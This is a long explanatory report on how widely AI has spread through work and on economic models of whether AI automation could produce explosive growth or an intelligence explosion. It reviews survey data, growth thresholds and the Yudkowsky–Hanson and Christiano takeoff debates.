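Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring the deepest level. In July 2026 the research group asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common office and knowledge-work tasks. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for the task, but only 10% said that AI did all or nearly all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, including analysing data and keeping records, fewer than 7% said this. Even these figures overstate what AI does alone, since workers used only 6% of its output unchanged.

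Generative AI has probably taken over at most a few per cent of tasks in the whole economy, which includes work such as driving, nursing and building. This is in addition to what older machines already do. Surveys of workers can also miss tasks that people no longer do at all, because nobody is left to report them. Epoch AI found some of these by asking about delegation, and 20% of respondents said that AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

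Employers describe much the same pattern. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* notes that among firms that reported any effect on workers' tasks, 66% said AI only helped people with them. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number, and just 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

### Who lags

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". They gave nearly 14,000 American workers a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI. But among the workers who do a given task, the share who use AI for it never exceeds 70%, and it exceeds 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks.

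*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Equitable Growth's summary of the same study, reports that 87% of computer research scientists and 5% of animal caretakers use AI. Nobody reported using it to drive a truck or to collect specimens from patients.

AI use also varies by industry. In May 2026, 40% of firms in the information sector and 34% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. Farming, transport and construction also lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national data. Firms that have adopted AI seldom use it in production or distribution, so although AI has reached every sector, it is used mostly for desk work.

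Differences between countries are even larger. Microsoft estimates that 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use AI, while the United States ranks only 21st. Average use is 27.5% in the richer "Global North" and 15.4% in the "Global South", and the gap has been widening, according to *17.8% of the world used AI in Q1 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's findings. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas also sees little sign that late adopters are catching up.

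Income explains only part of why AI adoption differs between countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documents large gaps in adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in the mix of workers and firms account for an important share of these gaps. Adoption is also correlated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI.

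### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, would expect this pattern. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as electricity and the Internet did, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades. They call those earlier technologies normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

They separate three processes. Invention produces better methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion happens when people adopt the products and then adapt their work to them. Laboratories can speed up invention a great deal without much effect on diffusion, which, as Narayanan told O'Reilly, depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models.

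Safety and legal requirements slow AI's spread further. Even if a model reads medical scans better than any radiologist, a hospital still has to test it on its own patients, get approval and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits delay the use of AI in safety-critical work for decades after it becomes technically possible. They also put little weight on exam and benchmark scores, which measure progress in methods but are weak evidence that a product is useful in a real job.

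Their argument is more about speed than the final outcome. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. The writer doubts that this should be called normal. Even slow diffusion could make the automation share very high if it goes that far.

### Agents that fit the existing job

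The main reply is that AI agents may not need the long reorganisation that electric motors required in factories. An agent that can read email, use a screen and keyboard, and take instructions could do a clerk's job using the same software. It could also do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting old databases, cleaning up records and writing the documents that regulators require.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024. He predicted a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could bring in much like a new employee. He thought it might arrive while firms were still struggling to fit earlier models into their work, so the economic gains could come in a jump.

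Some of the 2026 evidence supports this reply. People hand work over to AI most often in software, where agents can use a programmer's own tools and test the results. Workers are adopting AI without waiting for their employers, and they use it for more tasks as they gain experience. AI is also spreading faster than electricity did in American factories, where electric motors took nearly twenty years to supply 5% of the power.

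But a familiar interface does not remove the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Medical secretaries do much of their work on screens, and 61% of them would be expected to use AI based on one measure of what it could help with, but only 17% do. Equitable Growth reports similar shortfalls in other work with sensitive records, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter most. Business adoption was also slow in the first months of 2026, with no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

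The evidence to mid-2026 on the automation share favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but their timescale of decades is much less certain. The share of working hours in which people use AI will take about 35 years to reach half if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, but between eight and nine years if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year.

Shallow use today does not count heavily against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he expected it to come before the jump. The Danish records stop about two years after ChatGPT's launch, when most workplace AI was still a chatbot. A better test would be whether workers in screen-based jobs outside software quickly hand over more of their work to AI as agents improve. A single survey from July 2026 cannot show how fast that is happening.

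## How could AI in every sector make growth run away?

AI could make growth run away by turning labour into something an economy can build. At present, higher output pays for more machines but no longer leads to more people. AI that replaced workers would remove that limit, and if it also did research, each round of growth could be faster than the last. Economists' calculations of how much automation this would take range from 13% of tasks to nearly all of them.

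### Labour that money can buy

If an economy doubles its machines but not its workers, output less than doubles, because there are too few people to make full use of the machines. Standard growth models imply a rise of only about 26% if a third of national income goes to the owners of machines. But the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. As the economy adds more machines, replacing them eventually uses up everything it saves, and growth stops unless technology improves or the population rises.

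In Kremer's account of early history, extra output led to more people, until richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that each do one person's work could restore the link between output and the number of workers. An economy could double both its machines and these AI workers, which would double its output. Trammell and Korinek describe this as letting capital "self-replicate".

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same point to explain why earlier inventions did not speed up long-run growth. Those inventions raised what each worker could produce, but the supply of workers was still limited. They accept that history is a good reason not to expect explosive growth from a typical new technology, and they would not expect it even from cheap nuclear fusion. They think history is a much poorer guide to AI that could replace people in most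 or all jobs.

They also calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for output to grow by more than 30% a year, even without any further technological progress. Using a best guess of how much computation the human brain does, and the chip prices of the time, they estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, the economy would have to invest about a fifth of its output to grow that fast, which is a normal share for a Western country. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which is the upper end of the estimates, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced.

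Cheaper chips would help, and the study assumes that prices will fall tenfold in about eight years. But because the calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, it is better evidence that such growth is possible than that it is likely.

### Adding research to the loop

With fixed technology, an economy of machines and AI workers could grow very fast, but its growth rate would eventually become constant. The rate can keep rising only if technology also improves. Aghion and colleagues modeled several versions of this in 2017.

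In the simplest version, machines do all the work of producing goods. Suppose £100 of machinery produces £25 of goods a year and the economy reinvests a fifth of that, or £5. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machinery grows by 5% a year. If better technology then doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 10% a year. This is a Type I explosion, because the growth rate climbs as technology advances but stays finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, a larger economy improves its technology faster. Output in the model then becomes infinite at a definite date, provided research does not get harder too quickly.

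Growth can also explode when machines do only part of the work. Suppose that they do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research. In one version of the model, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 2% more machines, because the extra output pays for machines that produce still more output. Those machines do more research, which improves technology by another 2%. The gain has doubled in one trip around the loop, so growth explodes. If research were harder, and the extra machines improved technology by only 0.8%, each round would be smaller than the last and the process would fade. (The published proof of this result contained a mistake. Philip Trammell found it and supplied a correct proof, and Chad Jones, one of the three economists, has since posted another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

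This result holds only if extra machines can make up for a shortage of human work. Aghion and colleagues found that otherwise, growth explodes only if machines do every task.

They also raised an objection about incentives. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until a better one replaces it. If AI made inventions replace one another almost at once, that profit would disappear. Firms would stop paying for the parts of research that still needed people, and growth would taper off.

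### A model with four sectors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put numbers on these loops. By explosive growth they mean growth whose rate keeps rising, whether or not it has passed 30% a year. Their model has four sectors:

- Software research makes AI algorithms more efficient.
- Hardware research makes chips more powerful for their price.
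- General research raises productivity in the rest of the economy.
- The output sector produces goods and services, including the chips themselves.

In each sector, AI does some of the tasks that people used to do. The number of AI workers doubles if the economy has twice as many chips, if each chip becomes twice as powerful, or if the software needs half as much computing power for the same work. All four sectors therefore affect the number of AI workers, which in turn contribute to all four.

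Suppose that AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector and the number of AI workers rises by 1%. The amount of work done in each sector then rises by about 0.1%. To turn extra research into better technology, the economists use published estimates of how quickly research in each field gets harder. Once the effects have had time to build up, they are as follows:

- Output rises by 0.1%, which pays for 0.1% more chips.
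- Software becomes 0.1% more efficient.
- Chips become 0.5% more powerful, because hardware research has historically paid off much better than other research.
- General research raises productivity by about 0.03%. This adds about 0.05% to output, since a richer economy can afford more machines, and so pays for another 0.05% more chips.

Together, these effects increase the number of AI workers by about 0.75%. That is less than the initial 1%, so the next round adds only about 0.57%, and later rounds shrink toward zero. If each round were larger than the one before, growth would explode.

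The general condition for explosive growth is:

fY + (1 × fS) + (5 × fH) + (0.53 × fA) > 1

Here, fY is the automation share in the output sector, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in general research. If the share is the same everywhere, the left-hand side is 7.53 times that share, so it passes 1 when the share reaches about 13%. The table gives this total for several cases, with the dates from the simulations by Davidson and colleagues.

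| Tasks that AI does | Total | Time until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 8% in every sector | 0.60 | never |
| 13.3% in every sector | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| All software research, nothing elsewhere | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |

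Fully automating software research only just reaches the threshold of 1 by itself. Automating 5% of tasks in the other three sectors adds about 0.33 (0.05 × 6.53), which takes the total well past the threshold. In this model, even a little automation in the rest of the economy can turn progress that barely sustains itself into an explosion.

General research has the smallest weight. If AI did all the science and engineering outside computing but no other work, the total would be only 0.53.

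The low figure of 13% depends mostly on hardware research, which provides two-thirds of the total when automation is uniform. If its weight were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would be 20%. If AI did no hardware research at all, it would have to do about 40% of the tasks in each of the other sectors. (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, put the effect of automating a hardware research task at about ten times that of automating a task in final goods. The formula gives five times. The ratio is close to ten only in comparison with general research.)

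The last case in the table has a lower total than 20% automation everywhere, but output becomes infinite three years sooner, probably because software improves so quickly. The column cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. A loop that runs mainly through software can therefore complete each round faster than one that depends on the whole economy, which improves more slowly.

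Automation can also speed up growth a great deal below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that 8% automation in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect is this large because the rounds of feedback add up. If each round is half as large as the last, an initial gain of 1% eventually becomes 2%. If each is nine-tenths as large, it becomes 10%. The last few percentage points of automation before the threshold therefore raise growth much more than the first few.

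### What the 13% rests on

The main version of the model has no bottlenecks, so extra AI workers can always make up for a shortage of people. The model implies that a hospital where AI does 13% of the tasks could treat twice as many patients with the same doctors and nurses, if it had twice as much equipment and about 200 times as many AI workers. A real hospital would run out of nurses long before it could treat that many patients. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter. In a version of the model that includes them, growth can still explode, but only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

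The history of automation is another reason for doubt. The model combines the work of people and machines in the same way as economist Joseph Zeira's 1998 model. Aghion and colleagues point out that Zeira's model predicts faster growth, and a larger share of income for the owners of machines, as machines take over more tasks. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, but the growth rate and the owners' share were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

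One possible explanation, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. If that continued, AI could do more and more work without the automation share rising much. The 13% threshold is therefore best read as applying to an economy without the obstacles that have so far kept growth steady.

The dates are less reliable than the threshold. In the simulations, automation jumps to its new level at once and stays there. In practice it would rise gradually, which would delay the explosion, though continued increases would also strengthen the feedback. The simulations also use investment rates that the economists themselves call unrealistic. Lower rates would postpone the dates without changing the threshold, because investment does not appear in the formula. Just above the threshold, according to the column,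 output could take many decades to become infinite.

### Automation is not adoption

The model's 13% threshold refers only to tasks that AI does in place of people, so the economy has not necessarily passed it, even though about 45% of American workers use AI for their jobs.

Tasks also count in proportion to what people earn doing them. If AI took over a five-minute daily chore for everyone in an office, the office's automation share would rise by only about one percentage point.

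AI probably does about 3% of the tasks in the whole economy today. If it did the same share in hardware research, general research and the output sector, those three would add about 0.2 to the total. AI would then have to do about 80% of software research to reach the threshold, even with no bottlenecks anywhere.

### GATE, a model with bottlenecks

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which includes the bottlenecks that the main Davidson model leaves out. In the model, investment in chips and in hardware and software research increases effective computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Output then rises and pays for more investment. The tasks are imperfect substitutes for one another, so a shortage of human work limits how much the economy gains from abundant AI work.

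In simulations from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth accelerates long before AI can do every task. World output grows by more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to be able to do about 50 to 70% of them.

The model's standard settings gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho, who built it, considered extremely unlikely. They therefore added three obstacles to the model. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks. Workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks, which makes the remaining shortages worse. With all three obstacles, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still passes 30% a year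 around when AI can do every task.

The model's investment figures are hard to believe. In GATE, a benevolent planner invests whatever will give people the most consumption over time. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Adding investor uncertainty and the value of research that investors don't capture reduced the figure only to about 15% of world output.

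Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little, because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and even a costly effort to automate their work could pay off. They also accept that GATE may leave out something important that investors can see. That possibility should also lower confidence in GATE's growth forecasts, since such heavy spending drives growth in the model.

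GATE may also underestimate growth, because it leaves out AI's effect on general research, one of the main reasons economists give for expecting an explosion. Including that effect would often have made consumption infinite at some date, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. In models like this, where growth comes mainly from building more machines and AI workers, the growth rate commonly levels off once AI can do everything. An economy in GATE can therefore grow by more than 30% a year without a singularity.

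The model also leaves out the slow process of adoption, so it treats a task as automated as soon as AI can do it. If firms took 20 years to hand over the tasks that AI could do, growth would accelerate later and more gradually than in the simulations.

### If AI could do nearly everything

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can do most or all of the tasks people do. In their main argument for explosive growth, a second copy of every factory, office and worker should double output, and an economy with AI workers could make those copies. It would also do more research as it grew, so each doubling of its inputs would more than double its output.

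Doubling the machines and AI workers might not quite double output, because some inputs, such as land, are hard to copy. Using a standard estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still explode if the doubling raised output by at least about 60%.

The three studies differ in both what they include and what they mean by explosive growth.

| | Does AI do research? | Can the tasks left to people limit output? | Automation needed | Meaning of explosive growth |
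|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Yes | Not in the main version | 13% in every sector | The growth rate keeps rising |
| *GATE* | Only through spending on research | Yes | 50–70% of tasks | More than 30% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | In their main argument | In some calculations | Most or all tasks | More than 30% a year |

A large one-time gain could also look like explosive growth while it lasted. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI did 90% of tasks almost without limit and people moved to the other 10%, output would rise 100-fold and then level off, assuming moderately strong bottlenecks. Growth would average about 31% a year if the rise took 17 years, but less than 10% if it took 50.

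The 100-fold figure depends on a practically unlimited supply of AI work. At the time of the estimate, all the world's computing hardware could have run perhaps 100 million AI workers at most, fewer than the American labour force.

Erdil and Besiroglu then examine nine objections and find slow automation one of the more convincing. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, for instance, it would grow by about 12% a year, far faster than any rich country has grown for long but well short of 30%. They doubt that automation would take so long, and argue that even if it proceeded steadily, growth would be fastest at the end, when AI took over the last tasks that had been holding everything else back.

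They expect governments to control AI about as imperfectly as they have controlled nuclear weapons, because the economic and military rewards are so large. They cite England's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway. But the ban was meant to keep technology from other countries, so it is weaker evidence about rules on using a technology at home, such as a requirement that a doctor approve each prescription.

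Some people may also insist on human teachers or therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output would still rise eightfold if people kept a quarter of all tasks and the bottlenecks were severe. But growth would average more than 30% a year only if that increase took less than eight years.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of the nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that at least one of them would prevent it could still be high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of them each had a 15% chance of preventing it and the other four each had a 5% chance. If they were independent, the chance that none of them would prevent it would be only about 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu think they are correlated, because more capable AI would help to overcome many of them at once. This makes it more likely that none of the nine would prevent explosive growth.

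Overall, they estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly everything, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. Those odds do not apply to an economy in which AI does 13% of the work.

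## Would runaway progress begin in a few laboratories or across the whole economy?

Runaway progress would more likely begin in a few laboratories, because AI can probably take over software research sooner than other parts of AI development and repeat it faster. How far progress could go there is much less certain, since better AI also depends on chips, money and data from the rest of the economy. If a laboratory could set off runaway progress by itself, the spread of AI through every sector would be a result of that progress rather than its cause.

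### A leap inside a laboratory

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on a blog. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", a phrase quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that a single AI would end up far smarter than anything else in existence.

Yudkowsky's reason in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of their posts, is "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of production. When people invent better tools, their brains stay much the same, but an AI that improves its own design also becomes a better designer.

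*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) quantifies a modern version of this idea. It was written to support "AI 2027", a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The forecast starts by assuming that a company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies of this AI for every human researcher, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

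For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to reach it without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. They assume that the computing power used for training does not grow.

| Milestone | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | about 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
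| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

Coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but the first multiplier is only 5 because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Later steps go faster even though they are harder. For example, a step that requires 19 years of progress at the normal speed takes about nine months at 25 times that speed and four weeks at 250 times. The speed rises during this step, and the median forecast for it is four months.

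The three human-only estimates add up to 118 years of work, which AI would do in about 13 months. But the estimates are extremely uncertain. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years. Their range for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and they later warned that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The forecast is therefore useful for explaining how a leap inside a laboratory could happen, but it is weaker evidence that one will. The group later moved its dates back, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

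*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how much AI progress could accelerate once AI takes over all AI research. Their model has three main inputs: the initial speed-up, how quickly software research then gets harder, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in less than one year at about 20%. These are years of progress at recent rates, which came from chips and software together, although in the model all the gains come from software.

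In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much AI software could improve. They suppose that the first AI as capable as the best people takes about 10^29 arithmetic operations to train. A person learns with roughly 10^24, so software could become 100,000 times as efficient just by matching the brain. They guess that a further ten-million-fold improvement might be possible, for a total of about a trillion-fold. Effective compute, which counts a doubling of software efficiency the same as a doubling of chips, had recently been growing about tenfold a year, so a trillion-fold gain would equal about 12 years of progress at that rate.

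Training a leading model takes about three months, so Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think a leap to superintelligence within hours or days is very unlikely. Developers can make some improvements to a finished model much faster, but Yudkowsky's timescale of hours looks out of date. His argument could still be right even if the leap took a year.

A leap in AI that took a year could still look sudden to most workers. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that companies have good reason to train AI for AI research first, because those gains compound. A teacher or a novelist would then see little change for a year or two, and then a more abrupt change than researchers had experienced.

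### Why progress might come from everywhere

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company with a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this plan in real life. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones.

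Engelbart's team invented the computer mouse and showed it to the public in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

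Hanson also argued that information leaks to competitors. The winners in the transitions to farming and industry gained smaller leads over everyone else than the winners in earlier transitions in the history of life, mainly because competitors could copy more. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view as one in which each invention leads to others, as gears led to steam engines and then to railways.

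Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. This objection is fair because a better mouse does not make its inventor smarter. But Hanson's point about small insights also applies to AI. Today's language models learned from text that a large part of humanity wrote, run on chips from a worldwide supply chain, and have designs that draw on many groups' published research. A laboratory that stopped learning from outsiders would have to replace all of those contributions itself.

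Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a different case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of about 19% a year for four years.

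His main reason is that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy in a year, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will put it to work. In this view, AI changes the economy earlier than in Yudkowsky's, because the change does not require superintelligence.

AI Impacts, a research group, compared Christiano's definition with estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years. Almost every doubling of output followed an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. The only exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This supports gradual acceleration, but the figures for those early periods are mostly guesses.

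In *Paul Christiano*, a 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano now gives a chance of about one in three that superintelligence will arrive within a year if developers do not slow down. World output grows by about 3% a year, far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled the economy within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. It could still be slow if factories, regulation and customers' habits delayed the economic effects for several years. AI capability could then leap in a laboratory while output rose gradually. A comment on the 2018 post had warned that economic progress might not track technological progress.

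Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, 2025) disputes the idea that an intelligence explosion would come first and an industrial explosion would follow. A response to it, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, calls this the "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion" narrative. US labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to research that firms paid for and about the same to publicly funded research, which together make up about a fifth of the growth. They attribute about half to giving workers more and better equipment. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an AI that could do any job would create most of its value outside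 research.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will take over research before other work. They took a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that an AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, just one of which was among the five most important. The other tasks include preparing tissue samples, running equipment and directing studies. By the time AI could do all of that, it could probably do many routine jobs too.

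These arguments are stronger for science in general than for AI research. AI researchers work mostly on computers and can often measure within days whether a change has helped. Research could also start the acceleration even if it produced only a small part of the eventual value.

For AI research, Erdil and Barnett therefore rely on a different argument, about computing power. Researchers need chips to run experiments. If more research effort could make up for a shortage of chips only as easily as machines replace workers in American manufacturing, an acceleration from software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Laboratories would then need many more chips, and AI could help to supply them only by spreading through the semiconductor industry and its suppliers. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of how easily effort can replace chips in AI research, so the comparison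 with manufacturing is mainly a reason for caution.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the usual reply that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. It adds that better algorithms have provided about half of the growth in effective compute since 2020. But laboratories were also buying many more chips for experiments in those years, so we cannot tell from that record how fast algorithms would have improved without the extra chips.

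The two sides have moved closer together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that software improvement alone will set off an enormous leap within three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agree the difference is not huge, since either figure is high enough to need a serious plan.

### From software to chips to factories

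The two answers can also describe successive stages of one process. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops: AI improves AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
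|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a new model | 50% | a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

A loop "accelerates" here if each advance comes sooner than the last. Software's chance of accelerating is the closest to 50% because estimates of how quickly software research gets harder vary widely. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because robots that can build everything needed to make robots will double in number each time they copy themselves, and any improvement in their design shortens the next doubling. Acceleration could fail if materials became much harder to extract, although better methods have usually more than made up for scarcity.

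An early loop can keep running when a later one starts, so the chances rise as the loops combine. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. They call these estimates very rough and don't account for regulation or conflict, which would lower all of them.

An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would not require AI to spread further through the economy. One that also needed better chips would involve companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. One that needed all three loops would also involve mines, power stations and construction sites, and probably more countries, including China and the Gulf states, which can expand their industries quickly.

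One stage can lead to the next in several ways. In a "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, which would have taken about three years at the earlier pace, and then progress slows. The laboratory now has AI that is better at research than its own staff, but it has to wait for more or better chips. That AI can help design the chips, and later the robots that make them, so progress speeds up again after a pause.

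In a "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a million-fold within months. Before those gains run out, AI becomes good enough to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, so progress continues without a noticeable pause. In a "gradual" scenario, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress. It stays at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes runaway only once robots can expand chip production.

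Production could eventually be much faster than it is today. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total brainpower, in days. They acknowledge that a factory for general-purpose chips might never be that quick, because such chips, unlike a fly's brain, must be able to run whatever software they are given.

The wide spread of AI therefore helps cause runaway progress in the gradual scenario, but mostly results from it in the rapid one. Even in the gradual scenario, it matters most in the industries that supply chips, energy and robots. AI in schools and restaurants would directly contribute little to any of the three loops, but its users would help pay for them.

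### Customers already pay for chips

Companies that develop AI use their computing power both to serve customers and to do research. Subscriptions and business fees pay for part of it, and investors pay for the rest because they expect more customers. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion to run models for users and $5 billion for research and training. The company's revenue that year was about $3.7 billion. Serving users left about $1.7 billion of that, which would have covered a third of its research and training computing if it had had no other costs. Investors paid for most of the rest. These sums have since grown many times over.

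An insurance company that buys AI to help with claims is therefore also helping to fund the next model. Users can also contribute by complaining to developers when a model fails, or by allowing companies to train on their conversations.

This effect does not require AI to take over much work. Somebody who pays $20 a month to improve their emails adds nothing to the automation share, but 50 million such people would pay $12 billion a year. Surveys find that AI use today is widespread but shallow. Such use could therefore speed up AI research by helping to fund it, long before it had much direct effect on productivity.

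It also means that an explosion inside a laboratory would depend partly on diffusion. A software-only explosion would run on chips that somebody had already bought, and a company with more customers would probably have more chips. But Google could fund research from its advertising business rather than from AI customers, and a government could fund it from taxes. Diffusion makes the laboratory-first route easier to finance but may not be essential to it.

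### A network smarter than its parts

A third answer is that the network of people and machines is superintelligent, even though no single system in it is. This answer fits the comparison with the Internet most closely.

Networks of people already do things that no individual could, such as designing and building a passenger jet, without causing a singularity. To cause one, a network would also have to keep improving its own ability to solve problems, faster and faster.

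Vinge suggested in 1993 that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity, but he did not describe a detailed mechanism. The Internet has since grown from a few million users to most of humanity and changed how people work together, without showing any sign of pursuing aims of its own. This counts against the idea that size and connections are enough to create such an entity. It does not rule out one emerging from a network that includes capable AI systems, which the Internet lacked for most of that time.

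In 1996, as part of their work on the "global brain", Brussels researchers Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen compared web pages to brain cells and proposed that links should grow stronger when readers follow them. If many readers went from page A to B and then to C, the software would add a direct link from A to C. They tried this on a network of 150 common English nouns that started with random links. As people clicked between words that seemed related, the network came to connect words with similar meanings.

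The experiment showed that a network can learn associations that nobody programmed into it. But those associations came from its users' knowledge, so it learned only what people already knew. A stronger test would be whether a network gets better at solving new problems as people use it, without engineers redesigning it. Search engines and recommendation systems learn from clicks, but engineers still decide what they should learn to do, and companies often make holding people's attention the goal.

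Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made the idea more specific in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His "comprehensive AI services" are many systems that each do a limited job. One might propose a new design for an AI model, another might write the code, and a third might test it. Together they could develop new services, including better versions of themselves, which would be recursive self-improvement without any single AI improving itself. The services could eventually cover every task that people do.

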